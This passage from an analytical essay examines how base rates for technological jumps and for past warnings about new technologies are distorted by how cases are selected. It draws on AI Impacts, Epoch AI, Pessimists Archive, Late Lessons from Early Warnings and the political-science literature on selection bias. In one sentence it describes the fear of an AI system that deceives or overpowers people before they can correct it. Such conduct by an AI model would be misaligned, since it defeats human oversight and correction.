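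The jumps also cluster by type of metric. AI Impacts separated features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of a technology, from measures closer to its overall performance. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps of any size, an average of 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The 6 trends that approximated a product's overall performance had only 2 jumps, neither of them large.

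One explanation is that an engineer can build an enormous ship, even at a loss, as happened with the *Great Eastern*, but improving everything that matters about a product at once is much harder. An average over all 38 trends could therefore mislead AI forecasters in either direction, depending on whether the forecast concerns one narrow ability or general usefulness.

### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

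Sempere, who had heard about the *Great Eastern* from a Facebook group, warned against drawing a base rate from such a case and suggested working through a list instead. Sempere later did this with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, relying mostly on the Wikipedia article for each, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24 percent of the list, seemed big.

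Sempere guessed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' test, which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 percent after rounding up. An AI Impacts researcher then compared the two sets, which had eight technologies in common. Of these, Sempere had classed seven as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. Applying three in seven to Sempere's 12 gives about 5 out of 50, so the guess was reasonable, although eight technologies is a very small sample.

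The same researcher worried that some categories were much broader than others. The list includes both robotics and condoms, and a field as broad as robotics has many more places where a jump could occur. Sempere found big jumps in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow categories. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent in the narrow ones.

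Sempere's yearly estimate is less convincing. Excluding printing, the technologies with a big jump took 88 years on average to reach it, counting from 1750 or from their own beginnings. Sempere therefore estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. Multiplying this by the 10 percent of technologies that jump gives 0.1 percent a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. But the 88 years leave out the uneventful years after each jump. If the 50 technologies had existed for an average of 200 years, 4 jumps would amount to one per 2,500 technology-years, or 0.04 percent a year.

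The survey avoids asking people for jumps, but Wikipedia's editors also remember some technologies better than others. Sempere did not plot trends for most of the list, and acknowledged that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

### What the technology databases omit

Researchers who study technological progress have assembled much larger collections without looking for jumps. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) takes most of its data from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The database's compilers searched the literature for records of what technologies cost over time and chose records mainly by availability. About three-quarters of the technologies in the paper's final analysis are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

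Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk that falls by a typical amount each year, plus or minus some noise. They tested the model by forecasting costs from many past dates, using only the previous few years of data each time, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Very large errors were about as rare as a normal distribution implies.

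Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs appears at first to contradict the AI Impacts study. In their data, a technology that gets 10 percent cheaper each year typically has yearly noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. Ten extra years of progress in a single year would be a change of about 1.0, or ten standard deviations. If costs follow this model, even the smallest jumps in the AI Impacts study should practically never happen.

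The data cover too few years to reliably distinguish AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 percent a year from zero. The series for the 53 technologies in the analysis add up to about 1,000 years. At 0.1 percent a year, they should contain about one large robust jump, and there would be a 37 percent chance of finding none. The database is good evidence against a rate of 1 percent a year, which would produce about ten.

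The database also leaves out the moments when jumps are most likely. A technology enters the database once it has a series of costs, and each series follows one kind of product, such as transistors or polystyrene. Several of AI Impacts' jumps happened when a new kind of technology took a record from an old one, as aeroplanes did from ships. Separate cost curves for ships and aeroplanes might both be smooth. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This made sense for a study of improving technologies, but the remaining 53 can't represent technology as a whole.

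Patents offer a far more complete list of technologies than suggestions do. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97 percent of US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technological domains. It defines a domain as the overlap between a US patent class and an international one, and keeps every overlap with at least 100 patents. Because nobody had to remember or nominate a technology, obscure ones were included as easily as famous ones.

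Such a list would be a good sampling frame for a study of jumps, but the researchers had performance records for only 30 technologies. Among those, technologies whose patents were more central in the patent citation network tended to improve faster, and the researchers used this relationship to estimate an improvement rate for each of the 1,757 domains. The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8 percent for a domain of network software.

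Singh and colleagues give each domain a single average rate, assuming that technologies improve exponentially over the long run. A domain that improved steadily could get the same estimate as one that made all its progress in a single year. The set also omits anything that inventors did not patent, and all but one of AI Impacts' ten events happened before 1976. A better count of jumps would draw domains at random from a list like this one and collect the performance data that Singh and colleagues had to estimate.

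### Jumps in AI since 2024

The AI Impacts study included two areas of AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. One was image recognition up to AlexNet, a neural network whose 2012 results were a few years ahead of a very short trend. The other was chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, where the most noticeable point was about four years ahead of the trend. Both series ended before today's language models appeared.

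*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for sudden changes in the newer models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. A pair of straight lines described three of the measures best, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. On these measures, reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each of the first three measures, so the evidence for a jump depends partly on the choice of curve, as it does with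 the *Great Eastern*.

Most of this change is in the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, when the best score on the group's general index began growing 90 percent faster. Grace noticed that jumps and changes of speed tend to occur together. Of the 38 historical trends, 15 had a sharp change of speed, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Part of this overlap comes from the method, which can count the first two points of a faster period as jumps.

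*TasteVal* (2026), which measured the skill of AI systems at experimental research, relied less on human judgment to find breaks. The researchers tried a break at nearly every model and calculated how much better two separate lines fit the data than one. When they plotted research skill against general capability, the best break was at OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Two lines explained 95 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for one, and chance alone would produce a break this strong only about 3 times in 1,000. AI Impacts could have used a test like this for its longer trends instead of judging their robustness itself, but many of its other trends had too few points.

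Individual models can also be well ahead of a trend. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Several tests that people had used to compare Mythos with a rival were too easy to show the difference, because both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos was a nominated case. Epoch AI examined it because Anthropic had announced a leap and sceptics had disputed the claim, so its 7-month lead is not typical of new models.

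A jump of 7 months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but ten years of progress is a very large jump in a trend that moves this fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's general index in November 2025. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than an earlier trend would have predicted. At about 20 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 200 points, or ten times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An AI system could be alarmingly better than its predecessors and still fall far short of that, so a low base rate of discontinuities should do little to reassure someone worried about smaller jumps.

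In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within about three months. The choice of metric still matters. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

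The choice of AI trends also depends on which data exist. Epoch AI needed tests that could compare models released years apart to detect a change in speed, and few tests can do this. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. Abilities that are harder to score may have improved more steadily, or may have jumped without anyone measuring the jump.

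## Lists of past warnings chosen by their outcome

The AI Impacts researchers had to plot each trend that might contain a jump to find out whether it did, but people who collect past warnings usually know how each one turned out, and often choose it for that reason. *Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended and then drawing conclusions about how such cases end. It is the extreme form of the distortion that the ratio r measures. If a collector accepts only false alarms, r is infinite, and the set is 100 percent false alarms whether they make up 95 percent of all warnings or 5 percent.

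### The argument from overestimated risk

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and he cited Pessimists Archive as a record of these panics. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, made a similar argument later the same month at the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. His examples included Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's hostility to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design better copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

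Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but their examples need something like this to bear on AI:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The reasoning is an ordinary use of a base rate. The first premise is a claim about what usually happens in a reference class, and the second is that AI belongs to that class. The conclusion would be reasonable if the first premise were well supported and a reader knew nothing else about AI.

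The examples can't support the first premise. Writing, printing and trains are on LeCun's list because people overestimated their risks. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes the clippings in Pessimists Archive as all amusing in hindsight, a description that wouldn't fit an early warning about asbestos. The premise is therefore true by construction, because it covers only technologies whose risks people overestimated. To apply it to AI, a reader would already have to know that AI is one of them.

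The same method supports the opposite conclusion no less well. Someone could argue that AI is probably dangerous because it is a new technology, and airships, some pesticides and some food additives turned out to be dangerous.

Most of the flaw in these lists comes from choosing cases by their outcome, although critics often call it survivorship bias. The warnings about asbestos, for example, left plenty of records that a collector could find in any good library. Some of the flaw is survivorship bias, because nearly all of LeCun's examples are things that people still use. A technology that its makers abandoned because it hurt so many people is less familiar today and has probably left fewer traces. Even a collector who chose everyday technologies without considering how they turned out would therefore end up mostly with ones that proved tolerable.

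### Two stronger versions

Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not by itself show there is nothing to worry about. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he complains that a moral panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria. On this reading, his argument doesn't require most warnings to be wrong. If every important technology causes alarm, whether or not it is dangerous, then the alarm about AI doesn't help show whether AI is dangerous.

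This is a much better argument but supports a weaker conclusion. If alarm is uninformative, it can't be a sign of safety either, and readers should go back to whatever they thought about AI before they heard that people were frightened. They would still have to consider the reasons those people give.

LeCun's version explains why early warnings might usually fail. In an interview with The Hub before the debate, LeCun said that asking how to make AI safe now is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later put enormous effort into the problem, and people now fly without worrying. The early danger in such cases may be real, but people who warn about it leave out later fixes. Fire has escaped from engines many times, and engineers responded with firewalls and extinguishers. LeCun added that if people cannot make a technology safe, they drop it,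 as they dropped nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft.

Trial and error is a real mechanism, and it answers part of the objection. LeCun's account predicts that dangerous technologies will become safe, so the presence of such cases on the list is not just an accident of selection. But his argument also requires that people usually repair or drop a dangerous technology before it does the harm they were warned about. Many countries banned asbestos and leaded petrol only after decades of use. Those bans count as successes for trial and error unless success requires keeping the harm below some limit. Testing the claim would then require counting the cases on each side of that limit.

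The mechanism also works only if people can notice and survive the mistakes. Those who fear advanced AI mostly fear a system that deceives or overpowers people before they can correct it. We can't determine whether AI is like that from the number of turbojets engineers have made safe.

LeCun made one prediction that could count for or against this account. The interview describes the kind of language model behind ChatGPT as intrinsically unsafe, and LeCun bet that such models would disappear within five years, by June 2028, replaced by more controllable systems. If he is right, that would be a clear case of people dropping a dangerous design.

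### Coffee and the chain reaction

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out why intelligent people find this kind of argument persuasive. The example that prompted him was the argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut is a fish.

Alexander considered three charitable readings of the coffee story. It may be meant to prove that fears can be mistaken. It does show that, but this refutes only people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few are. The story may instead be meant to remind listeners of other groundless panics they know about. They should then also remember the dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, and the reminder is useful only if the panics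 outnumber those dangers. Or the story may be offered as one small piece of evidence among many, which would be fair only if the speaker had come across it by chance.

Alexander then noticed that an argument from the other side had the same form. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the possibility of a practical nuclear chain reaction. Less than 24 hours later, another physicist, Leó Szilárd, worked out how one could happen. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but admitted that it too uses one mistaken prediction to cast doubt on another. Scientists have also correctly said that perpetual-motion machines are impossible.

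The Rutherford story may be slightly better evidence than the coffee story. Rutherford knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone, so his story shows that even a leading expert can overlook a method nobody has thought of yet. One case is enough to show how such an error can happen. Neither story helps estimate how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, or how often the public is wrong when it is afraid.

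Estimating how often warnings prove right would require comparing the number of groundless fears with the number of neglected dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had done this, that it might be impossible even in principle, and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90 percent of public argument. One difficulty is that whether coffee belongs on a list of false alarms depends on which warning the collector has in mind. Some of coffee's early opponents were kings and queens who feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organise in coffee houses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

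### Collections of warnings that came true

People who favour precaution have their own lists. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collects hazards that authorities were slow to act on after the first warnings, including asbestos, benzene and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. Every case is a missed warning, so the volume can show how officials missed them but not how often early warnings are right. Critics raised the question of false alarms, and the second volume included a check of 88 alleged false alarms.

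In their 2017 book *Warnings*, security specialists Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy tried to learn from missed warnings. They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their past cases, as NDU Press (2017) lists them, include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the rise of Islamic State. From these cases they built a four-part template, which Big Think describes as covering the qualities of the person giving the warning, the reaction of those in power, the nature of the predicted event, and the critics. They used it to look for Cassandras among people giving warnings today.

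Clarke concludes in *Cultivating Cassandras* that society is failing to act on the advice of experts who are "very likely to be right". The past cases cannot show how often such experts are right. According to Big Think, Cassandras are always experts with strong data whom other experts dismiss. But many experts who had data they considered strong and were dismissed turned out to be wrong.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings that their colleagues dismiss, and 10 prove right, 8 of them supported by strong data. If strong data also supported 72 of the 90 wrong warnings, then 8 of the 80 well-supported warnings were right. That is 10 percent, the same as for dismissed warnings in general, so strong data did not make a warning more likely to be right. If strong data supported only 9 of the wrong warnings, then 8 of the 17 well-supported warnings were right, or 47 percent, and such warnings would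 be worth taking very seriously. A book about only the 10 correct warnings could not show which case was true, because it would leave out the wrong ones.

Clarke and Eddy may still have good judgment about whom to believe. The reviewer in *Book review* (2018), on the Bayesian Investor blog, thought they were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how. Without that explanation, it is hard for anyone else to test their skill or learn it.

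### Actions taken decades ahead

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe problem long before it arrived, as people working on AI risk are trying to do. The researchers collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher then spent about 30 minutes on each lead and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, such as how severe the threat was, how new it was, and whether the wider scientific community was already concerned.

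The final score was a weighted average of seven criteria, with about two-thirds of the weight on how many years ahead people had acted and how little feedback they had while working on a solution. For comparison, the researcher also scored two cases that others had already studied in depth. Szilárd's attempt to keep research on the chain reaction from Nazi Germany scored 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, scored 5.70.

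The researcher could not find enough information to score one of the leads, a 2006 conference on cryptography that would withstand quantum computers. None of the other 19 scored above Szilárd. Antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11, largely because Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes. The American response to the supposed Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s scored lowest, at 3.22.

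Half an hour is a short time to judge a case like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The researcher gave a range for each score as well as a best guess, and for more than half of the cases the top of the range was above 7.24. The survey therefore shows that good precedents are hard to find quickly, but it is only weak evidence that Szilárd's is the best.

AI Impacts selected its cases better than *Warnings* did in one respect, because its researchers looked for early action regardless of the outcome. The set therefore includes Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* and preparations for religious apocalypses, both of which rested on predictions that failed. But a case could enter the set only if someone had acted and someone else remembered it. AI Impacts hoped to learn whether humanity fails to solve problems in advance because its attempts fail or because nobody tries, and a list of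 attempts cannot show how often nobody tried.

The most informative result is that the cases had more feedback than the researchers expected. On a scale where 10 meant almost no feedback, the average score was 3.8 and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina had the lessons of earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could watch how other countries' wars went. The researchers had looked for cases with little feedback, which biased the search against this result, so it is fairly good evidence that people who prepare for a distant threat can usually learn as they go. This supports LeCun's argument about trial and error.

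AI Impacts also offers a less comforting interpretation, that AI is unusual and will provide less feedback than these cases did. Another reason for caution is that people may rarely try to solve a problem when they can't tell whether their efforts are working. If so, the problems with the least feedback would be missing from any list of attempts.

### Four kinds of technology

The table below divides 1,000 imaginary new technologies by whether anyone warned about them and whether serious harm followed. It also shows which of these groups each real collection draws its cases from.

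| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | 30 technologies (*Late Lessons*, *Warnings*, some of the AI Impacts survey) | 170 technologies (Pessimists Archive, some of the AI Impacts survey) |
| **Nobody warned** | 20 technologies (no collection) | 780 technologies (no collection) |

In this population, 170 of the 200 warnings (85 percent) were false alarms, so an optimist is right that most warnings come to nothing. But 15 percent of the technologies that people warned about did serious harm, compared with 2.5 percent of the others (20 out of 800). A warning therefore goes with six times the risk, so a pessimist is also right that warnings deserve attention. Trading examples from the top row would not show them that their views are compatible.

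Combining the two kinds of list would not reveal the 85 percent. The number of clippings in Pessimists Archive depends on how much time its editors and readers have spent looking, and the number of chapters in *Late Lessons* depends on what the agency chose to commission, so the ratio of clippings to chapters is no guide to the ratio in history. A researcher who drew separate random samples of harmful and harmless technologies could learn more, because medical researchers have a method for correcting such samples.

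The sixfold figure also depends on the bottom row, the technologies that arrived without warnings, and nobody collects those cases. If Andreessen were right that every important technology causes a panic, that row would be empty. All 1,000 technologies would have come with warnings, 50 of them would have done serious harm, and a warning would leave the risk at 5 percent, the same as before. Whether warnings are worth listening to therefore depends partly on how many technologies arrived without any, and uneventful arrivals are easily forgotten. Lists of past warnings also can't include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

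### The argument in political science

Political scientists long argued over the same mistake, which they call selecting on the dependent variable. Many of them studied revolutions, wars or economic booms by picking a few and asking what they had in common. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) explained why studying only fast-growing countries is not enough to explain growth. If two of them share some feature, a researcher can credit the feature with their growth only after checking that slow-growing countries lack it.

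Geddes tested a popular theory that controlling trade unions helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and controlled their unions. Geddes scored labour repression in each country from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a much larger group of developing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

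Researchers who specialised in East Asia had not necessarily picked the region for its growth. But its economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing by region had much the same effect as choosing by outcome. Similarly, choosing technologies still in everyday use comes close to choosing ones that turned out to be safe.

King, Keohane and Verba (1994) add in *Determining What to Observe* that having too few cases can be as bad as having the wrong ones. Three case studies, however detailed, cannot show which of seven plausible explanations is correct. The same problem affects Clarke and Eddy's template, which has four parts, each covering several possible factors, but rests on a small number of disasters. King and his co-authors object more strongly to studies in which every case has the same outcome, which they say can reveal nothing about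 causes and advise researchers to avoid.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that selection bias is serious but thought that this advice went too far and that Geddes's example was weaker than it looked. They illustrated the usual effect with made-up data in which each unit of a cause raises the outcome by 0.77 units. When they kept only the cases with high outcomes, the slope fell to 0.18. A case with little of the cause can reach a high outcome only if something else raises it, so the remaining cases have similar outcomes whether they have much of the cause or little. Such selection usually hides a real cause, whereas Geddes found a relationship that was strong in the selected countries and absent elsewhere.

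Collier and Mahoney suspected that the choice and coding of countries explained the difference. Three of the seven East Asian countries seemed to be missing from Geddes's comparison of the more advanced developing countries. They expected the relationship to reappear if the comparison included those three and counted Chile, Argentina and Uruguay as countries where powerful unions had led to economic crisis.

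A list chosen by outcome can therefore mislead in two ways. Readers of *Warnings* might think a feature sets Cassandras apart when mistaken experts share it. They might also overlook a feature that matters. For example, if expertise makes a warning more likely to be right, readers could not discover this by comparing the people in the book with each other, because they are all experts.

### What such lists can test

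Collier and Mahoney argue that researchers can use cases that all ended the same way to form new hypotheses, eliminate some old ones, and ask what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, reports that many researchers also think it safe to trace the sequence of events within such a case, since this involves no comparison between cases. Collier and Mahoney had warned that studying a case closely does not cure selection bias. The two positions are compatible, because a careful history can establish why people ignored the warnings about Fukushima without showing how often people ignore similar warnings.

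Levy also defends selecting on the outcome when the claim concerns a necessary condition, something without which the outcome cannot happen. The political scientist Douglas Dion made this argument in a 1998 article. Its Portuguese translation, *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (Dion 2011), uses data that Geddes collected on whether military defeat leads to revolution in Latin America, to test a theory of the sociologist Theda Skocpol. Five defeats did not lead to a revolution within 20 years, and one did, in Bolivia. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 happened without such a defeat beforehand.

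The five defeats without a revolution refute the claim that defeat always leads to revolution, but they are irrelevant to the claim that revolution happens only after a defeat. Mexico and Nicaragua count against that second claim, and a researcher who looked only at revolutions would have found both. Dion adds that a looser definition of outside threat might cover these two countries as well, so whether they are counterexamples depends on the definition used.

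A weaker claim is that defeat makes revolution more likely. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that Geddes's data support this claim. One defeat in six led to a revolution, while only two revolutions occurred in all the years without a recent defeat. Skocpol's study could not have shown this because it did not provide the figures needed to compare the two probabilities. Most claims about warnings are of this weaker kind. People disagree about how much a warning should raise the estimated risk, since hardly anyone believes that a warning guarantees disaster or that disasters never come without one.

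A list of missed warnings can still test some claims about necessary conditions. Suppose the claim is that authorities ignore a correct warning only when acting on it would cost a powerful industry money. One clear counterexample would refute it, and *Late Lessons* is a good place to look for one. If every case fits, the result is harder to interpret, because everyone who gave those warnings could also read and write. Only a comparison with warnings that authorities heeded would show whether the industry's money mattered any more than literacy did.

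Andreessen's claim that every technology that matters has caused a panic needs the opposite test, because it treats importance as a sufficient condition for panic. A researcher would have to start from a list of important technologies and search newspapers for evidence that people accepted any of them calmly.

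## Deciding whether a past warning was wrong

Even with a complete list of past warnings, calculating the rate of false alarms requires deciding which warnings were wrong. The rate can vary greatly with the rule used to decide.

The best-documented example comes from a dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should sometimes act against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say the principle leads to many needless regulations, and they have published long lists of examples. But for the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the editors asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable.

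### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 of the critics' examples and checked whether each was a false alarm. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), in the second volume of *Late Lessons*, listed every case with its source and category.

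The researchers found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Publications by four authors or pairs of authors supplied 51 of the 88 cases, and one 1998 review of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health is a source for 28.

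A case counted as a *regulatory false positive* if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant 67 to 95 percent, on a scale borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but a decision to study the problem further did not.

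To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. If the reviews disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Category | What put a case there | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
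| Real risk | A hazard, and people or nature exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 | 32% |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones | 32 | 36% |
| Unregulated alarm | An alarm, but no action by regulators | Coffee and pancreatic cancer | 11 | 13% |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Some other risk from the same activity | Nuclear power | 7 | 8% |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 | 7% |
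| Regulatory false positive | Both conditions met | Saccharin | 4 | 5% |

The most expensive of the four false positives was the American swine flu warning of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before health officials suspended the programme over reports that it was causing a rare nerve disease. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccinations cannot explain why the epidemic never came.

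The other three were also American. In 1977 regulators required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not cause it in people. In 1968 regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animal studies suggested harm. They were then slow to approve irradiation for other foods, although later reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest.

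Hansen and colleagues reviewed cases that critics of the precautionary principle had listed as false alarms. By their coding, nearly a third were real dangers, including the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. This suggests that the critics' lists were unreliable. It is weaker support for the paper's conclusion that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, because the critics had picked the cases as examples of failure. To find out how often regulators act needlessly, someone would have to start from a list of regulations.

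### How the definition affects the count

Hansen and his co-authors say the critics worry about both the regulation of risks that do not exist and the over-regulation of minor ones. Their definition covers only the first. If a government spends heavily to remove a tiny but genuine risk, the case counts as a real risk under their definition, even though the critics may have had exactly this kind of case in mind.

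The definition also excludes alarms that regulators did not act on. Large studies found no link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), but health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout, so the MMR scare was an unregulated alarm. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objected to the requirement that regulators acted in an article on Cambridge Network, though it wrongly placed MMR among the unresolved cases. The requirement makes sense for a study of how often regulators overreact, but a study of how often public alarm about a technology proves groundless should count MMR. The second question is closer to what people argue about when they compare AI with past panics.

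High confidence that something is harmless is also very hard to reach. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They also say that people often describe saccharin and food irradiation as among the most tested hazards. A needless restriction on an obscure chemical would attract much less research, so it would probably stay unresolved. The rule may therefore identify false alarms mainly among famous cases. If the 88 cases contained 20 false alarms, a rule that recognised only one in five would identify 4.

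Some cases also fit more than one category. Hansen and Tickner decided that nuclear power was not a false positive, partly because of radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity, which critics had left out when discussing accidents and radiation leaks. They add in a footnote that it could equally be an unregulated alarm, because the United States never formally banned new plants. With food irradiation, they could not rule out risks to workers, so they considered only the safety of consumers and counted the case as a false positive. If they had judged food irradiation as broadly as nuclear power, they would probably have left it unresolved and counted three false positives instead of four.

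Even the number of cases depends on whether the researcher counts claims or substances. Second-hand smoke appears three times in the list, coded as a real risk for lung cancer, as too narrow a definition of risk for breast cancer, and as unresolved for hearing problems. A researcher who counted substances would have had one case and would have had to choose one of the three codes for it.

### Cox's criticism

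The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought that checking the critics' examples was an excellent idea but that Hansen and his co-authors had done it badly. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and unclear statistical associations as known causes. They had also taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were real. Cox pointed out that even a non-existent risk can count as "real" under such criteria, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

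The criticism is partly justified because the 2013 chapter required high confidence of no harm before counting a warning as a false positive, but set no matching level of confidence for counting a risk as real. The risks it counts as real range from global warming to monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring. Cox's objection is most persuasive for small doses of chemicals, where the evidence often consists of animal tests and weak associations, and it hardly affects cases like the ozone layer.

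Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that interpreting the science is partly subjective and that other researchers might categorise some of the cases slightly differently. They say they made their coding as transparent as possible so others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they remain confident that genuine false positives are few.

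How much Cox's criticism changes the result depends on whether the disputed cases become unresolved or false positives. Suppose a stricter coder rejected 7 of the 28 real risks. If all 7 became unresolved, there would still be only 4 false positives. If all 7 proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, there would be 11. Cox's criticism is a good reason to classify the 7 as unresolved, but counting them as false positives would require evidence that each was harmless.

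### Five rates from the same cases

The published categories make it possible to recalculate the share of false alarms under other rules.

| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own definition | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| The same, without the unresolved cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Only false positives and real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Unregulated alarms also count as false, without the unresolved cases | 15 | 56 | 27% |
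| Every case counts as false unless the study found a real risk | 60 | 88 | 68% |

The second rule is better than the first for most purposes. The first leaves the 32 unresolved cases in the total, which in effect counts them all as warnings that were not false. The last rule makes the opposite mistake and treats a lack of proof of harm as proof of safety. The fourth comes closest to measuring how often an alarm is groundless, but 27 percent is probably too high for these cases, because an alarm that regulators ignored may still have been justified. One of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that many users blamed for serious infections.

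None of these figures is a rate for warnings in general. The critics chose the 88 as supposed failures, so false alarms should be more common among them than among all warnings. But the critics may also have missed needless rules about obscure products, so the figures could be too high or too low.

### Warnings that were right about the effect

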